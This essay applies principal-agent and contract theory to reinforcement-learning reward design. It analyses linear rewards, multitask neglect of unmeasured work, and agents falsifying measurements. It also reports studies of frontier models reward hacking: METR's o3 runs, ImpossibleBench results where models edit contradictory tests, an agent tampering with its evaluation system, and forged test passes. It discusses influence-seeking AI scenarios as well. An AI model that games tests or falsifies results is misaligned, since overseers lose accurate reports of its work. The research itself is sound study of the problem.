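With a fixed share, the principal can keep at most 1/3 per round, either by paying 1/3 of output for moderate work or 2/3 for hard work. She can do better by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that. The agent works hard during the first half, and by the end of it hard and moderate work have built up the same total payoff, well ahead of idling. Once the pay stops, hard work loses its lead over idling faster than moderate work does because it takes more effort, so the agent switches to moderate work and keeps doing it unpaid until the last round. The principal averages 5/12 per round.

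Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, when the principal uses only linear contracts, the best strategy against mean-based learners is to offer a fixed share and later drop it to zero. In some cases this leaves both sides better off than the best fixed contract. Switching to zero gains the principal nothing against more sophisticated learners with no swap regret, meaning that they could not have done better by consistently replacing one action with another. The advantage also shrinks if the principal is unsure how many rounds there will be.

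A designer who loses nothing by giving reward has little use for this trick, because she can keep the reward high and get a success in every round, whereas switching it to zero produces a success in only three-quarters of them. But the delay in the agent's response still matters to her, because an agent that learns in this way and has earned a lot of reward through a loophole may keep exploiting it for some time after she closes it.

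### Revising the reward between versions

Carroll's principal writes one contract and keeps to it, while a designer often trains one version of an agent, studies it and adjusts the reward for the next. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, models a principal who similarly hires a series of agents and observes each one's action, including its cost and the odds of each outcome, before writing the next contract. Each agent cares only about its own round.

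If later agents can do at least everything the earlier ones could, a linear contract is best in every round, whatever the principal did before. If all the agents have the same options, a linear contract is best in the first round and remains best as long as the earlier contracts were linear. After a non-linear contract, the best choice for the last round may be to repeat it, or to also give the agent a share of the output it left the principal.

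When the available actions never change, the principal can learn from what an agent turns down. Suppose she offers half of output, and the agent takes the known action, which produces 50 or 150 at a cost of 25. The agent earns 25 on average after costs, so no free action can produce more than 50 on average, or the agent would have preferred it. If she offers half again, the next agent has no reason to do anything else, and her guarantee rises from 25 to 50. If new actions can appear between rounds, the first agent's choice doesn't limit what the next agent might do, so her guarantee stays at 25.

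Successive AI systems tend to gain abilities, so the case with growing options usually fits them better. In that case, a designer can infer little from one version's good behaviour about what the next version might find. Liu concedes that being able to observe an action's cost and odds is a strong assumption. A designer comes closer to meeting it than most employers do, because she can run a trained policy thousands of times, but she still has to measure true output in those runs.

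### The dispute over AI risk

Economists and AI researchers have disagreed about whether principal-agent theory gives any reason to doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two ways AI could go badly. In the first, machine learning gets better at producing what people can measure, at the expense of what they want. In the second, training produces influence-seeking behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson interpreted this as a claim about agency rents, which are what an agent earns beyond the minimum it needs. He argued that those rents would have to be enormous for people to end up worse off than before, and that anyone who thinks AI is so different from the cases economists have studied should have to show why.

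In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario needs such high rents, and he said it doesn't. He expects AI systems to earn rents and grow rich collectively, while people may also become richer in absolute terms. In his scenario, the harm comes later, when people have lost much of their share of influence over the future and may face conflict with the systems that gained it. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the theory does not contradict him, because it covers how much an agent can extract, not what it does afterwards.

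Carlier and Davidson also consider accidents in which a very capable system does something catastrophic that its designers never thought of. In most principal-agent models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, so these accidents cannot occur. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI system that controls the climate. He replied that it is easy to model a principal who rewards such a system for reducing carbon dioxide, assumes it will capture carbon, and overlooks a chemical reaction that would remove the carbon dioxide but kill everyone. He said nobody should take the literature to mean that such incentives cannot arise. Carlier and Davidson add that the models' results depend heavily on their assumptions, and that they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

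Hanson replied in the comments that people can call any theory limited or sensitive to its assumptions. He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their workers can do, so if this caused many failures that existing models missed, economists would have reason to model it. Carlier and Davidson had said such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost immediately from their assumptions. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

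Carroll's theorem gives some support to each side. The principal in his model doesn't know everything her agent can do, and it isn't obvious from that assumption that she should use a linear contract, so economists can learn something by modelling this kind of ignorance. But she knows that she may have missed something, and she sees the true output whatever the agent does. The principal in the climate example sees only carbon dioxide. A reward linear in carbon removed would give the agent as much reason to use the deadly reaction as a threshold reward would, and Carroll's guarantee would not protect that principal.

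Carlier and Davidson also note that AI systems will probably not work for wages. They don't expect this to change the models much, because an agent might want other resources, such as computing power. Their reasoning would hold for a deployed agent that kept some of the computing power it earned, because the designer would give up a resource to reward it, and Carroll's formula for the share would matter again. But in ordinary training the reward is only a number that the algorithm uses to update the policy, so their reasoning doesn't apply.

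### Does the agent pursue its reward?

In the same comments, one reader suggested treating the contract as a metaphor for the AI's motivational system, which the designer sets directly and no court has to enforce. But training may not produce an agent motivated by its reward. A worker reads the contract before deciding what to do, whereas a trained policy often never receives its reward as an input. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, and the behaviors that earned reward remain when training ends.

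Different policies can earn the same reward. If every test in training is accurate, a policy aimed at repairing faults and one aimed at making tests pass may behave identically, in which case no reward scheme based on the test results, linear or not, can separate them. They behave differently once the agent encounters a program with a faulty test. Christiano's influence-seeking patterns are a more worrying version of the same problem, since a system that seeks influence may also do well in training.

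The KL bound concerns only which policy training selects, so it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. But it applies only to tasks like those in training. Carroll's theorem applies more widely because it assumes the agent responds to the contract in whatever situation it faces. A policy trained under a linear reward may instead repeat a learned behavior in new situations where that behavior no longer produces much output.

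The objection also gives some reason for optimism about gaming. Training can reinforce only what the agent tries, so if a coding agent never edits a test file during training, the reward available for doing so doesn't affect it. This is weak protection against a capable agent that explores widely, and the Qwen team's agent tried tampering with the evaluation system.

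## What if the reward measures only part of what the designer wants?

A linear reward for tests passed gives a coding agent no reason to gamble, but it doesn't reward the agent for writing readable code. Increasing the reward doesn't help, because it draws more of the agent's effort towards the tests and away from qualities they don't measure.

### Why weak incentives can be best

Holmström and Milgrom studied this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They assumed linear pay, based on their 1987 theorem, and asked how high the rate should be when several tasks compete for the agent's attention. One of their examples is teachers paid by test scores. Critics of such pay preferred a fixed wage, and the model shows when a fixed wage is better.

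Suppose the principal can measure one of two tasks, without error, and cannot measure the other at all. If the agent does some of both, the best rate for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂·d,

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to her, and d is the effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit it adds to the measured one. If these values are 10 and 8 and the agent withdraws half a unit, the best rate is 10 − 4 = 6. If the unmeasured work is worth 24, the formula gives −2, which would penalise useful work. An agent that can lower its own score at no cost would respond by doing so, and the principal then does best to offer no incentive at all. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the best rate rises above 10.

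Their second example is a homeowner who hires a contractor. She can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without them. The contractor is happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide it as she asks. But because he finds an hour of work equally burdensome whatever he does with it, any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes him put all that work into finishing on time. The fixed wage is therefore best.

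Holmström and Milgrom maximise the combined payoff of both parties, so their results don't depend on saving money on wages. The homeowner should pay a fixed wage even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The case for weak incentives therefore still holds in AI training, where reward is free. But they point out that it depends on the agent doing some useful work without an incentive. A model that already writes decent code has good habits that it could lose, but a randomly initialised policy would learn nothing if the designer withheld the reward.

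Some of the business evidence Holmström and Milgrom cite fits this account. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Holmström and Milgrom argue that franchisees have a reason to look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, and that a manager on commission would lack that reason. The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. Prendergast's (1999) review also reports that workers shift towards the tasks that earn them pay, and notes the prediction that complex jobs will mostly lack explicit performance pay.

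A measure can also respond to every part of the work but in the wrong proportions. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally does not give ideal incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. How well the best contract works depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

For example, suppose half of the faults in a program have four tests each and the other half have one, and all are equally worth repairing. The agent sees which kind it faces before choosing its effort, e, at a cost of e²/2. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the designer, so she would like one unit on every fault, for a net value of 0.5 per fault. Suppose she rewards the agent α per test passed, and each unit of effort passes four tests on the first kind of fault and one on the second. The agent then puts 4α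 into each heavily tested fault and α into each of the others. A rate of 0.4 brings average effort to the desired one unit, but the average net value is only 0.32. Cutting the rate to about 0.29 raises it to 0.37, because the agent overworks the heavily tested faults less. Dividing each fault's reward by its number of tests would remove the distortion.

### An agent with 100 units of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Their five axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are, that the agent responds to the evaluation, that its resources are finite, and that combining tools creates new dimensions of quality. They then assume that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

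- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

Here wᵢ is the value of dimension i to the designer, and rᵢ is its weight in the reward. The fraction λ measures how much the reward drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to aims the agent already shares with the designer.

Suppose an agent splits 100 units of effort between correctness, which the designer tests, and maintainability, which she doesn't. Each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward weight on correctness equals its true value of 1.

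| Motivation that comes from the reward | Effort on correctness | Effort on maintainability | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Nine-tenths | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 10 |

When the agent moves the first 30 units of effort from maintainability to correctness, the designer loses only about 5% of the value, because the last units spent on anything add the least and the extra correctness makes up for most of the loss. The designer loses far more when the agent moves the remaining 20. A steeper reward has the same effect as a more reward-driven agent. If half of the agent's motivation comes from the reward and the designer quadruples the reward rate for correctness, the agent spends 96 units on correctness and 4 on maintainability, and the value falls to 11.8.

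Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, Dᵢ, which is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. In the second row of the table, it is 1 for correctness and 0.5 for maintainability. The designer can often calculate rᵢ directly from a reward model and ask experts to estimate wᵢ, so she can rank the dimensions by risk before deployment. For example, if raters struggle to tell uncomfortable correct answers from pleasing wrong ones, the reward model will put too much weight on pleasing the user, and the index predicts flattery.

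The ranking is useful, but Wang and Huang are wrong to treat an index below 1 as a sign that a measured dimension gets too little effort. If the reward weight on correctness is 0.8 and half of the motivation comes from the reward, the index for correctness is 0.9. The agent still spends about 76 units on correctness, well above the ideal 50, because the index for maintainability is even lower.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under axioms that nobody working on alignment should deny, but the axioms alone don't imply it. In their model, the agent neglects unmeasured work because the formula for its weights rewards every measured dimension but not that work. Suppose an evaluator gives the agent a single score equal to the total value of its work. One score for two dimensions of quality satisfies the axiom about limited evaluation, yet an agent maximising it would split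 its effort 50 to 50. Wang and Huang object that a single score throws away most of the information about quality. It does, but the agent needs only an accurate total. The practical difficulty is finding an evaluator who can judge that total.

They also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools, because the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of tools, but evaluation budgets don't grow that fast. The table below assumes that every pair of tools adds a dimension of quality, that the designer can measure five dimensions per tool, and that all dimensions are equally valuable and have the same square-root returns as before.

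| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Dimensions measured | Value lost if half the motivation comes from the reward | Value lost if all of it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 3.5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 90% |

Coverage does collapse, as they claim, but this leads to the loss only if the agent is motivated by little besides the reward. When half of its motivation comes from elsewhere, the few measured dimensions eventually receive such a small share of the total effort that the others hardly suffer. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and checking the aspects of quality that nobody evaluates, but they don't report doing so.

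### When a little reward helps and more hurts

To follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice, a designer has to make the reward weak relative to whatever else limits changes in the agent's behaviour. With a KL penalty of strength β, that means keeping the ratio of reward to β low. GRPO rescales rewards, so under it she would have to strengthen the penalty or stop training early instead of shrinking the reward.

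To see the effect, suppose the reference policy makes three kinds of attempt. Half are hasty, passing 2 tests and scoring 2 for maintainability, which the designer doesn't measure. Another 49% are careful and score 8 on both. The remaining 1% are narrow patches that pass all 10 tests and score 0 for maintainability. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these averages:

| Reward per test divided by β | Tests passed | Maintainability |
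| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 2.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

A weak reward improves maintainability without measuring it, because careful attempts replace hasty ones. Under a strong reward, narrow patches replace the careful attempts. The bottom row uses the same settings as the earlier KL training example.

In general, as the reward gets stronger, average maintainability changes at a rate equal to the covariance between maintainability and tests passed across the agent's current attempts. This covariance is positive at first and turns negative once the agent has mostly stopped making hasty attempts. A designer who finds before training that code with good test scores tends to be maintainable has therefore learned little about whether that will be true after training.

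### Why almost any two rewards can conflict

The table above shows one measure going wrong, and a theorem about reinforcement learning shows how general the problem is. A policy's expected return is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. It equals

J = Σ R(s, a)·F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does that, with the same discount for later occasions. Expected return is therefore linear in these frequencies, whatever the reward is. A threshold bonus fits the formula as well as a pass rate does, as long as the state records how many tests have passed.

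Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards it for only the attic and the bedroom, and it always cleans the same set of rooms, her reward never conflicts with what the rooms are worth to her. Any switch that earns the robot more reward earns it at least 1 more, and not cleaning the kitchen loses her at most 1. If she rewards it for the attic alone, the two conflict, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to her.

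The first pair is safe only because the robot cannot act at random. If it could, it might clean the attic half the time and do nothing else, for an average of 0.5 under both rewards. It might instead clean the kitchen every time and the attic a fifth of the time, which is worth 1.2 to the owner but earns only 0.2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards never conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is short if the agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. If two rewards never conflict and each distinguishes between some policies, then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. We can score every other policy from 0 to 1 between those extremes, once for each reward.

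Suppose a policy scores 0.3 under the proxy, which is the reward the designer uses, and 0.7 under the true reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 under both, because expected return is an average. Switching from the first policy to the coin toss raises the proxy score and lowers the true score, so the two rewards conflict. Such conflicts are impossible only if every policy has the same score under both rewards, in which case the rewards rank all policies identically.

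Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for policies that cannot remember the outcome of a coin toss, and when the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But if the designer considers only a finite list of policies, some useful pairs of different rewards never conflict.

Linearity in this sense does not protect against gaming, because every reward that fits the formula has it, including rewards with thresholds and caps. It is also why mixing two policies can expose a conflict.

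The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that an agent would never discover. For example, a dishwashing reward would rank a policy that solves climate change too low, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. But they also cite an experiment in which training on hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

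*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. In the 100-unit example, correctness alone is a hackable proxy if the agent already produced more than 10. An agent that began by wasting 60 units and splitting the other 40 evenly would produce 8.9, so training it on correctness alone would still be an improvement.

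### Adding what the reward leaves out

Adding a few more of the things the designer wants to the reward may not be enough, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why. In its model, the designer cares about many attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the reward includes only some of them. The agent reduces the others to free resources for the rewarded ones. In one example, the designer of a recommender system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the reward covers, the total value of all four eventually falls below where it started.

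In the 100-unit example, the total value stops falling at 10 because maintainability cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow attributes to fall much further. Suppose an attribute at level s is worth 1 − e^(−s), and each unit of correctness the agent adds takes a unit from maintainability. The total value is highest, at 0, when both are at zero. Raising correctness to 1 makes the total −1.1, raising it to 3 makes it −18, and raising it to 5 makes it −146. They prove that if pushing the world far enough in any direction is always either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the loss from any fixed incomplete reward has no limit, even if the reward includes 99 of 100 attributes.

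The designer has two possible remedies. The first is to have the agent leave every attribute missing from the reward unchanged. A suitable reward for the other attributes then rises only when total value does, but this is hard to arrange when the designer cannot list what she has omitted. The second is to keep revising the reward, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up.

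These problems come from what the reward leaves out, not from how it combines what it measures, so they don't count against linear rewards in particular. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study how to combine the measured features. An agent divides a budget of effort among actions, and an evaluator sees only features, such as scores, that rise with effort on certain actions. They prove that if a rule that never penalises better features can get the agent to divide its effort as the evaluator wants, a linear rule can too.

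Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. To add some numbers, suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 4 to the test score and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework score. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two count equally, an hour of study earns 3 points on average and an hour of either shortcut earns 2, so the student studies. The student also studies at any other weight on the test between 25% and 75%.

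Suppose the shortcuts add 7 points instead. Half an hour on each then adds 3.5 points to each score, more than an hour of study does. No rule that rewards higher scores can make studying the better choice, however the evaluator weights or curves the scores. Nor can any such rule encourage work that raises no feature, since the agent can always move effort from it to something that does. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is therefore consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that unmeasured work is at risk. Applying the theorem also requires the evaluator to know the shortcuts, because a new one may make her weights wrong.

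Linear pay also has the best guarantee in Zuo's model of several tasks, described earlier. *Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo, 2024) derives the rates. If the total value is the sum of the tasks' values, and doubling every effort multiplies the agent's cost by 2 to the power k, the best rate for each task is its value divided by k. With values of 10 and 6 and a k of 2, the rates are 5 and 3, so the reward weights the tasks in proportion to their values. But Zuo assumes an unbiased signal for every task, and the principal cannot apply these rates when she has no signal for one of them.

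Zuo also considers a principal who doesn't know what each task is worth and tries to estimate it from past results. Noise in a signal weakens its apparent connection with value, so an ordinary regression tends to underestimate the importance of tasks that are hard to measure, and a reward based on it would give those tasks too little weight. Zuo instead uses changes in the contract, which alter the agent's effort but are unrelated to the noise, to estimate how much the effort itself matters.

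Whether adding a term to the reward helps depends on what can raise that term besides the work the designer wants. In a variant of the 100-unit example, the agent is motivated only by reward, and the designer adds an automatic maintainability score. The agent may be able to raise that score with cosmetic changes, such as comments that explain nothing. As before, the return on each kind of work is proportional to the square root of the effort spent on it.

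| What raises the added score | Weight on the score | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No score added | 0 | 10 |
| Real maintainability only | 1 | 14.1 |
| Real maintainability only | 2 | 13.4 |
| Real work, and cosmetic changes twice as effectively | 1 | 8.2 |
| Real work, and cosmetic changes twice as effectively | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Cosmetic changes only | 1 | 7.1 |

An accurate score closes most of the gap even if the designer gets its weight wrong by a factor of two. A score that is easier to raise with cosmetic changes than with real maintenance creates a new gap at full weight, because the agent puts two-thirds of its effort into cosmetic changes. The score is still worth including at a low weight, since even a little real maintenance is valuable when the agent was doing none before. But if the score doesn't respond to real maintenance at all, giving it any weight makes the result worse.

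More capable agents may find more ways to raise each score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that designers can keep up by adding detail. They prove that, under their conditions, a fixed reward for outcomes would have to carry a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's true preferences before a sufficiently capable agent could maximise it safely. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing periodic simulation tests. The proof relies on the strong assumption that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal would turn out far worse than acting at random. They propose limiting the agent's capabilities, and show that the right limit can both avoid catastrophe and produce valuable results.

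Where no acceptable score exists, Holmström and Milgrom suggest changing the job. An employer can restrict what a worker does instead of paying for results the employer cannot measure. Similarly, a designer could stop the coding agent from editing files unrelated to the fault. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For software, one agent might repair faults for a test-based reward while another, trained without that reward, makes the code readable. Dividing the work this way succeeds only if the tasks are separable, and a hurried repair may leave the second agent with code that is very hard to clean up.

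## What if the agent can falsify the measurement?

An agent that can falsify the measurements can game even a reward that covers every part of the work. In Carroll's model, the reward for falsifying would count as a private benefit, and a large enough private benefit eliminates his guarantee.

### What falsifying costs the agent

The damage depends on how much an agent loses by falsifying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents really produce anything from 0 to 200 points, and that the designer rewards each recorded point with 0.5. An agent that adds f false points loses 0.02f², so the loss from adding a little more is 0.04f per point. The agent stops when this reaches the 0.5 it gains per point, at f = 12.5. Every agent therefore adds 12.5 false points, whether it really produced 10 or 190.

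Suppose she instead pays a bonus of 50 for reaching 100. An agent with 80 real points needs 20 false ones, which cost it 8, so it falsifies. An agent with 50 real points would need 50 false ones, which would cost as much as the bonus is worth. Only agents with between 50 and 100 real points falsify, each adding just enough to reach 100. If real output is spread evenly from 0 to 200, the average agent adds 6.25 false points under the bonus, half as many as under the linear reward.

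The linear reward still does less harm in this example. The designer can subtract 12.5 from every score to recover the real output, whereas a score of 100 under the bonus could come from any real output of 50 or more. Each real point also still earns the agent the full 0.5 under the linear reward. Under the bonus, an agent that is going to reach the target by falsifying gains only by having one fewer point to falsify, which is worth about 0.2 at 95 real points.

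Companies show a similar pattern around zero profit. *Can Earnings Manipulation Create Value* cites an estimate by Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) that 30–44% of firms with small losses adjust their accounts enough to report a profit. At the telecommunications company Nortel, executives earned part of a bonus for one profitable quarter, more for two in a row, and more again for four in a row. *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2006) recounts that Nortel paid out more than $50 million after a profitable first half of 2003. The next year, it revised its earnings downwards and fired its chief executive.

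The comparison changes if falsifying has a one-off cost. Suppose an agent with 100 real points can record 200 at a cost of 10. Under the linear reward, its reward rises from 50 to 100, so it gains 40 after the cost. If the reward stops rising at 110 points, the false record adds only 5, which is less than the cost. The table gives the results for other agents and costs, with 200 as the highest score any agent can record.

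| Cost of falsifying | Linear: 0.5 per point | Bonus of 50 for reaching 100 | 0.5 per point up to 110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02f² for f false points | Every agent adds 12.5 | Agents from 50 to 100 add their shortfall | Agents below 110 add up to 12.5 |
| 0.6 for each false point | Nobody falsifies | Agents from about 17 to 100 add their shortfall | Nobody falsifies |
| 10 once, for any number of points | Agents below 180 record 200 | All agents below 100 falsify | Agents below 90 falsify |
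| Nothing | All agents below 200 record 200 | All agents below 100 falsify | All agents below 110 falsify |

The second row is the best case for a linear reward. If the agent loses 0.6 for every point it falsifies, it has no reason to falsify as long as the reward never rises by more than 0.6 per point. Within that limit, a linear reward with a slope of 0.6 gives the strongest incentive for real work.

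In the third row, the total amount an agent can gain matters more than the slope. This favours a cap, but only for agents whose honest score is near the cap. An agent that falsifies the measurement under the linear reward gets 100 regardless of what it produces, so it has no incentive to do any work. When falsifying has no downside, only a completely flat reward removes the incentive to do it, but the agent can't learn anything from a flat reward.

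### How strong the reward should be

A designer who rewards true output can make the reward as large as she likes. Falsification gives her a reason to keep the reward smaller, because in the first example doubling the reward rate also doubles the number of false points.

Suppose an agent can add e real points at a cost of 0.02e², the same as for false ones. At a rate of α, it adds 25α of each. An employer ultimately has to cover these costs, since otherwise the agent won't take the job. At a rate of 1, the agent adds 25 real points worth 25, but spends 12.5 on the work and 12.5 on falsifying, so nothing is left. At a rate of 0.5, it adds 12.5 real points and spends 6.25 altogether, which leaves 6.25. If real work costs ke² and falsifying costs cf², the best rate is

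α = c/(c + k).

It is a half when the two cost the same, and rises to 0.8 when falsifying costs four times as much.

An AI designer doesn't pay the agent's costs, so this calculation doesn't transfer directly. But if she uses the scores to choose between agents, and some falsify more easily than others, she may want a lower rate because it reduces falsification and makes the scores more accurate. Suppose an honest agent has 110 real points, and another has 100 but can add f false points at a cost of 0.02f². At a rate of 0.5, the second agent records 112.5 and outscores the first. At 0.2 it records 105, and the designer ranks them correctly.

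### The best contract is rarely a straight line

In most economic models that allow falsification, plain linear pay is no longer the best contract. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study two parties who share a risk, one of whom has an uncertain endowment, dislikes risk, and can falsify the result at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify is flat over a lower range of results. Above that range it rises by less than one for each extra unit, and under a further condition it consists of straight segments. This contract is for sharing risk and doesn't have to motivate work, although its graph resembles a linear bonus. Lacker and Weinberg also find that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though not at the highest results.

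Crocker and Slemrod also account for the need to motivate work. In their model, a manager chooses how hard to work, sees the firm's true profit, and then reports a figure to the owner, who sees only the report. A small exaggeration does the manager almost no harm, and larger ones do increasingly more. Any bonus that rises with reported profit therefore causes some exaggeration, but a flat bonus gives the manager no reason to work, so the owner does best by tolerating some falsification.

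In Crocker and Slemrod's model, shares in the firm work better because their value depends on true profit. A manager who could afford to buy the whole firm would need no bonus and would have no reason to exaggerate. Crocker and Slemrod assume the manager can't afford it, so the owner has to add a bonus based on the report.

In their worked example, true profit lies between 0 and 1, and exaggerating by e costs the manager e²/2. The manager exaggerates until the slope of the bonus equals e. Under the best contract, the manager doesn't exaggerate at the lowest and highest profits, and exaggerates most when profit is about 0.37. The bonus is therefore flat at both ends and steepest in between, rather than linear.

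Solving their equations for a manager with no shares shows that, under the best contract, a manager whose true profit is 0.37 reports about 0.72. The best linear bonus pays about 24% of reported profit, and every manager then exaggerates by 0.24. After subtracting the costs of work and falsification, the linear bonus achieves about 96% of what the best contract does, so the owner loses little by using it, at least with these cost functions.

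Under the best contract in the example, a higher true profit always leads to a higher report. Investors who know the contract can therefore infer the true profit from the report, so the falsification wastes effort without deceiving them. In *Lying to Speak the Truth* (Povel and Strobl, 2023), the principal sees both realised output and a report that the agent may have manipulated. Letting the agent manipulate selectively can even make the report more informative about the agent's effort.

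A training algorithm doesn't infer the true value from a falsified measurement in this way, although subtracting the group's average would cancel any inflation that every attempt shared. But if the agent falsifies the measurement in only some attempts, the algorithm makes those attempts more likely.

### Falsification as a rare behaviour in training

A trained agent spends no money and risks no prosecution when it falsifies a measurement. A KL penalty subtracts β·ln(1/q) from the reward of a policy that always does something the reference policy does with probability q. If the reference policy forges test results in one attempt out of a thousand and β is 0.04, the penalty for always forging is about 0.28. If each passed test adds 0.1 to the reward, three false passes add 0.3, which exceeds the penalty. An agent that can alter the program that runs the tests may also be able to turn any number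 of failures into passes while incurring the penalty only once.

The shape of the reward can make a large difference here. Suppose half of the reference policy's attempts are hasty and repair two faults out of ten. Another 49.9% are careful and repair eight, and the remaining 0.1% repair nothing but record ten passes. With the same KL penalty, the best policy gives these results:

| Reward | Attempts that forge | Average faults repaired |
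| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 per pass | 23% | 6.2 |
| 0.1 per pass, up to eight | 0.2% | 8.0 |
| 0.8 for at least eight passes | 0.2% | 8.0 |
| 1 for all ten passes | Nearly all | About 0 |

The reward capped at eight passes works because a forged attempt earns no more than a careful one. An all-or-nothing reward for ten passes is the worst choice because no honest attempt ever earns it, and the linear reward falls in between. Even in this example the cap has a drawback, since it gives the agent no reason to learn to repair the last two faults. Whether a cap has the same effect in real training runs would have to be tested.

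The cap also works only if honest work can reach it. On a harder program where honest attempts never repair more than two faults, all four schemes lead almost entirely to forgery. The designer would have to lower the cap to two passes to remove forgery's advantage, and then the agent would earn no extra reward for learning to repair more faults.

### What AI agents do when they can cheat

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 model on two collections of tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was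 different.

Unlike RE-Bench scores, HCAST scores can't exceed 1, and many are pass-or-fail. METR doesn't say that the cap reduced cheating, and the benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that it did. The cap did make cheating harder to detect. On RE-Bench, METR could start by looking for suspiciously high scores. On HCAST, a forged 1 looks the same as an honest one, so METR had another model read the runs. A designer who caps the reward should therefore keep a record of the uncapped score.

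Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped on the task where METR tried it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 70% to 95% when METR added one of four instructions. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR made only 20 runs with each prompt, so the differences between them mean little, but cheating clearly remained common. METR also paid the people it hired to try its tasks more for higher scores, and it knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

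METR was testing a finished model, so these scores were not rewards. METR infers that the model learned in training that such behaviour increases reward. The results show what the agent does when it has the chance, but not which reward scheme produced that behaviour.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating without judging each run. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and made the tests contradict the written specification, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent that follows these instructions must fail the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

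OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks with a changed expected result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. SWE-bench uses real faults in large programs. On short programming problems with a changed expected result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer models in Anthropic's Claude family cheated less than an older one.

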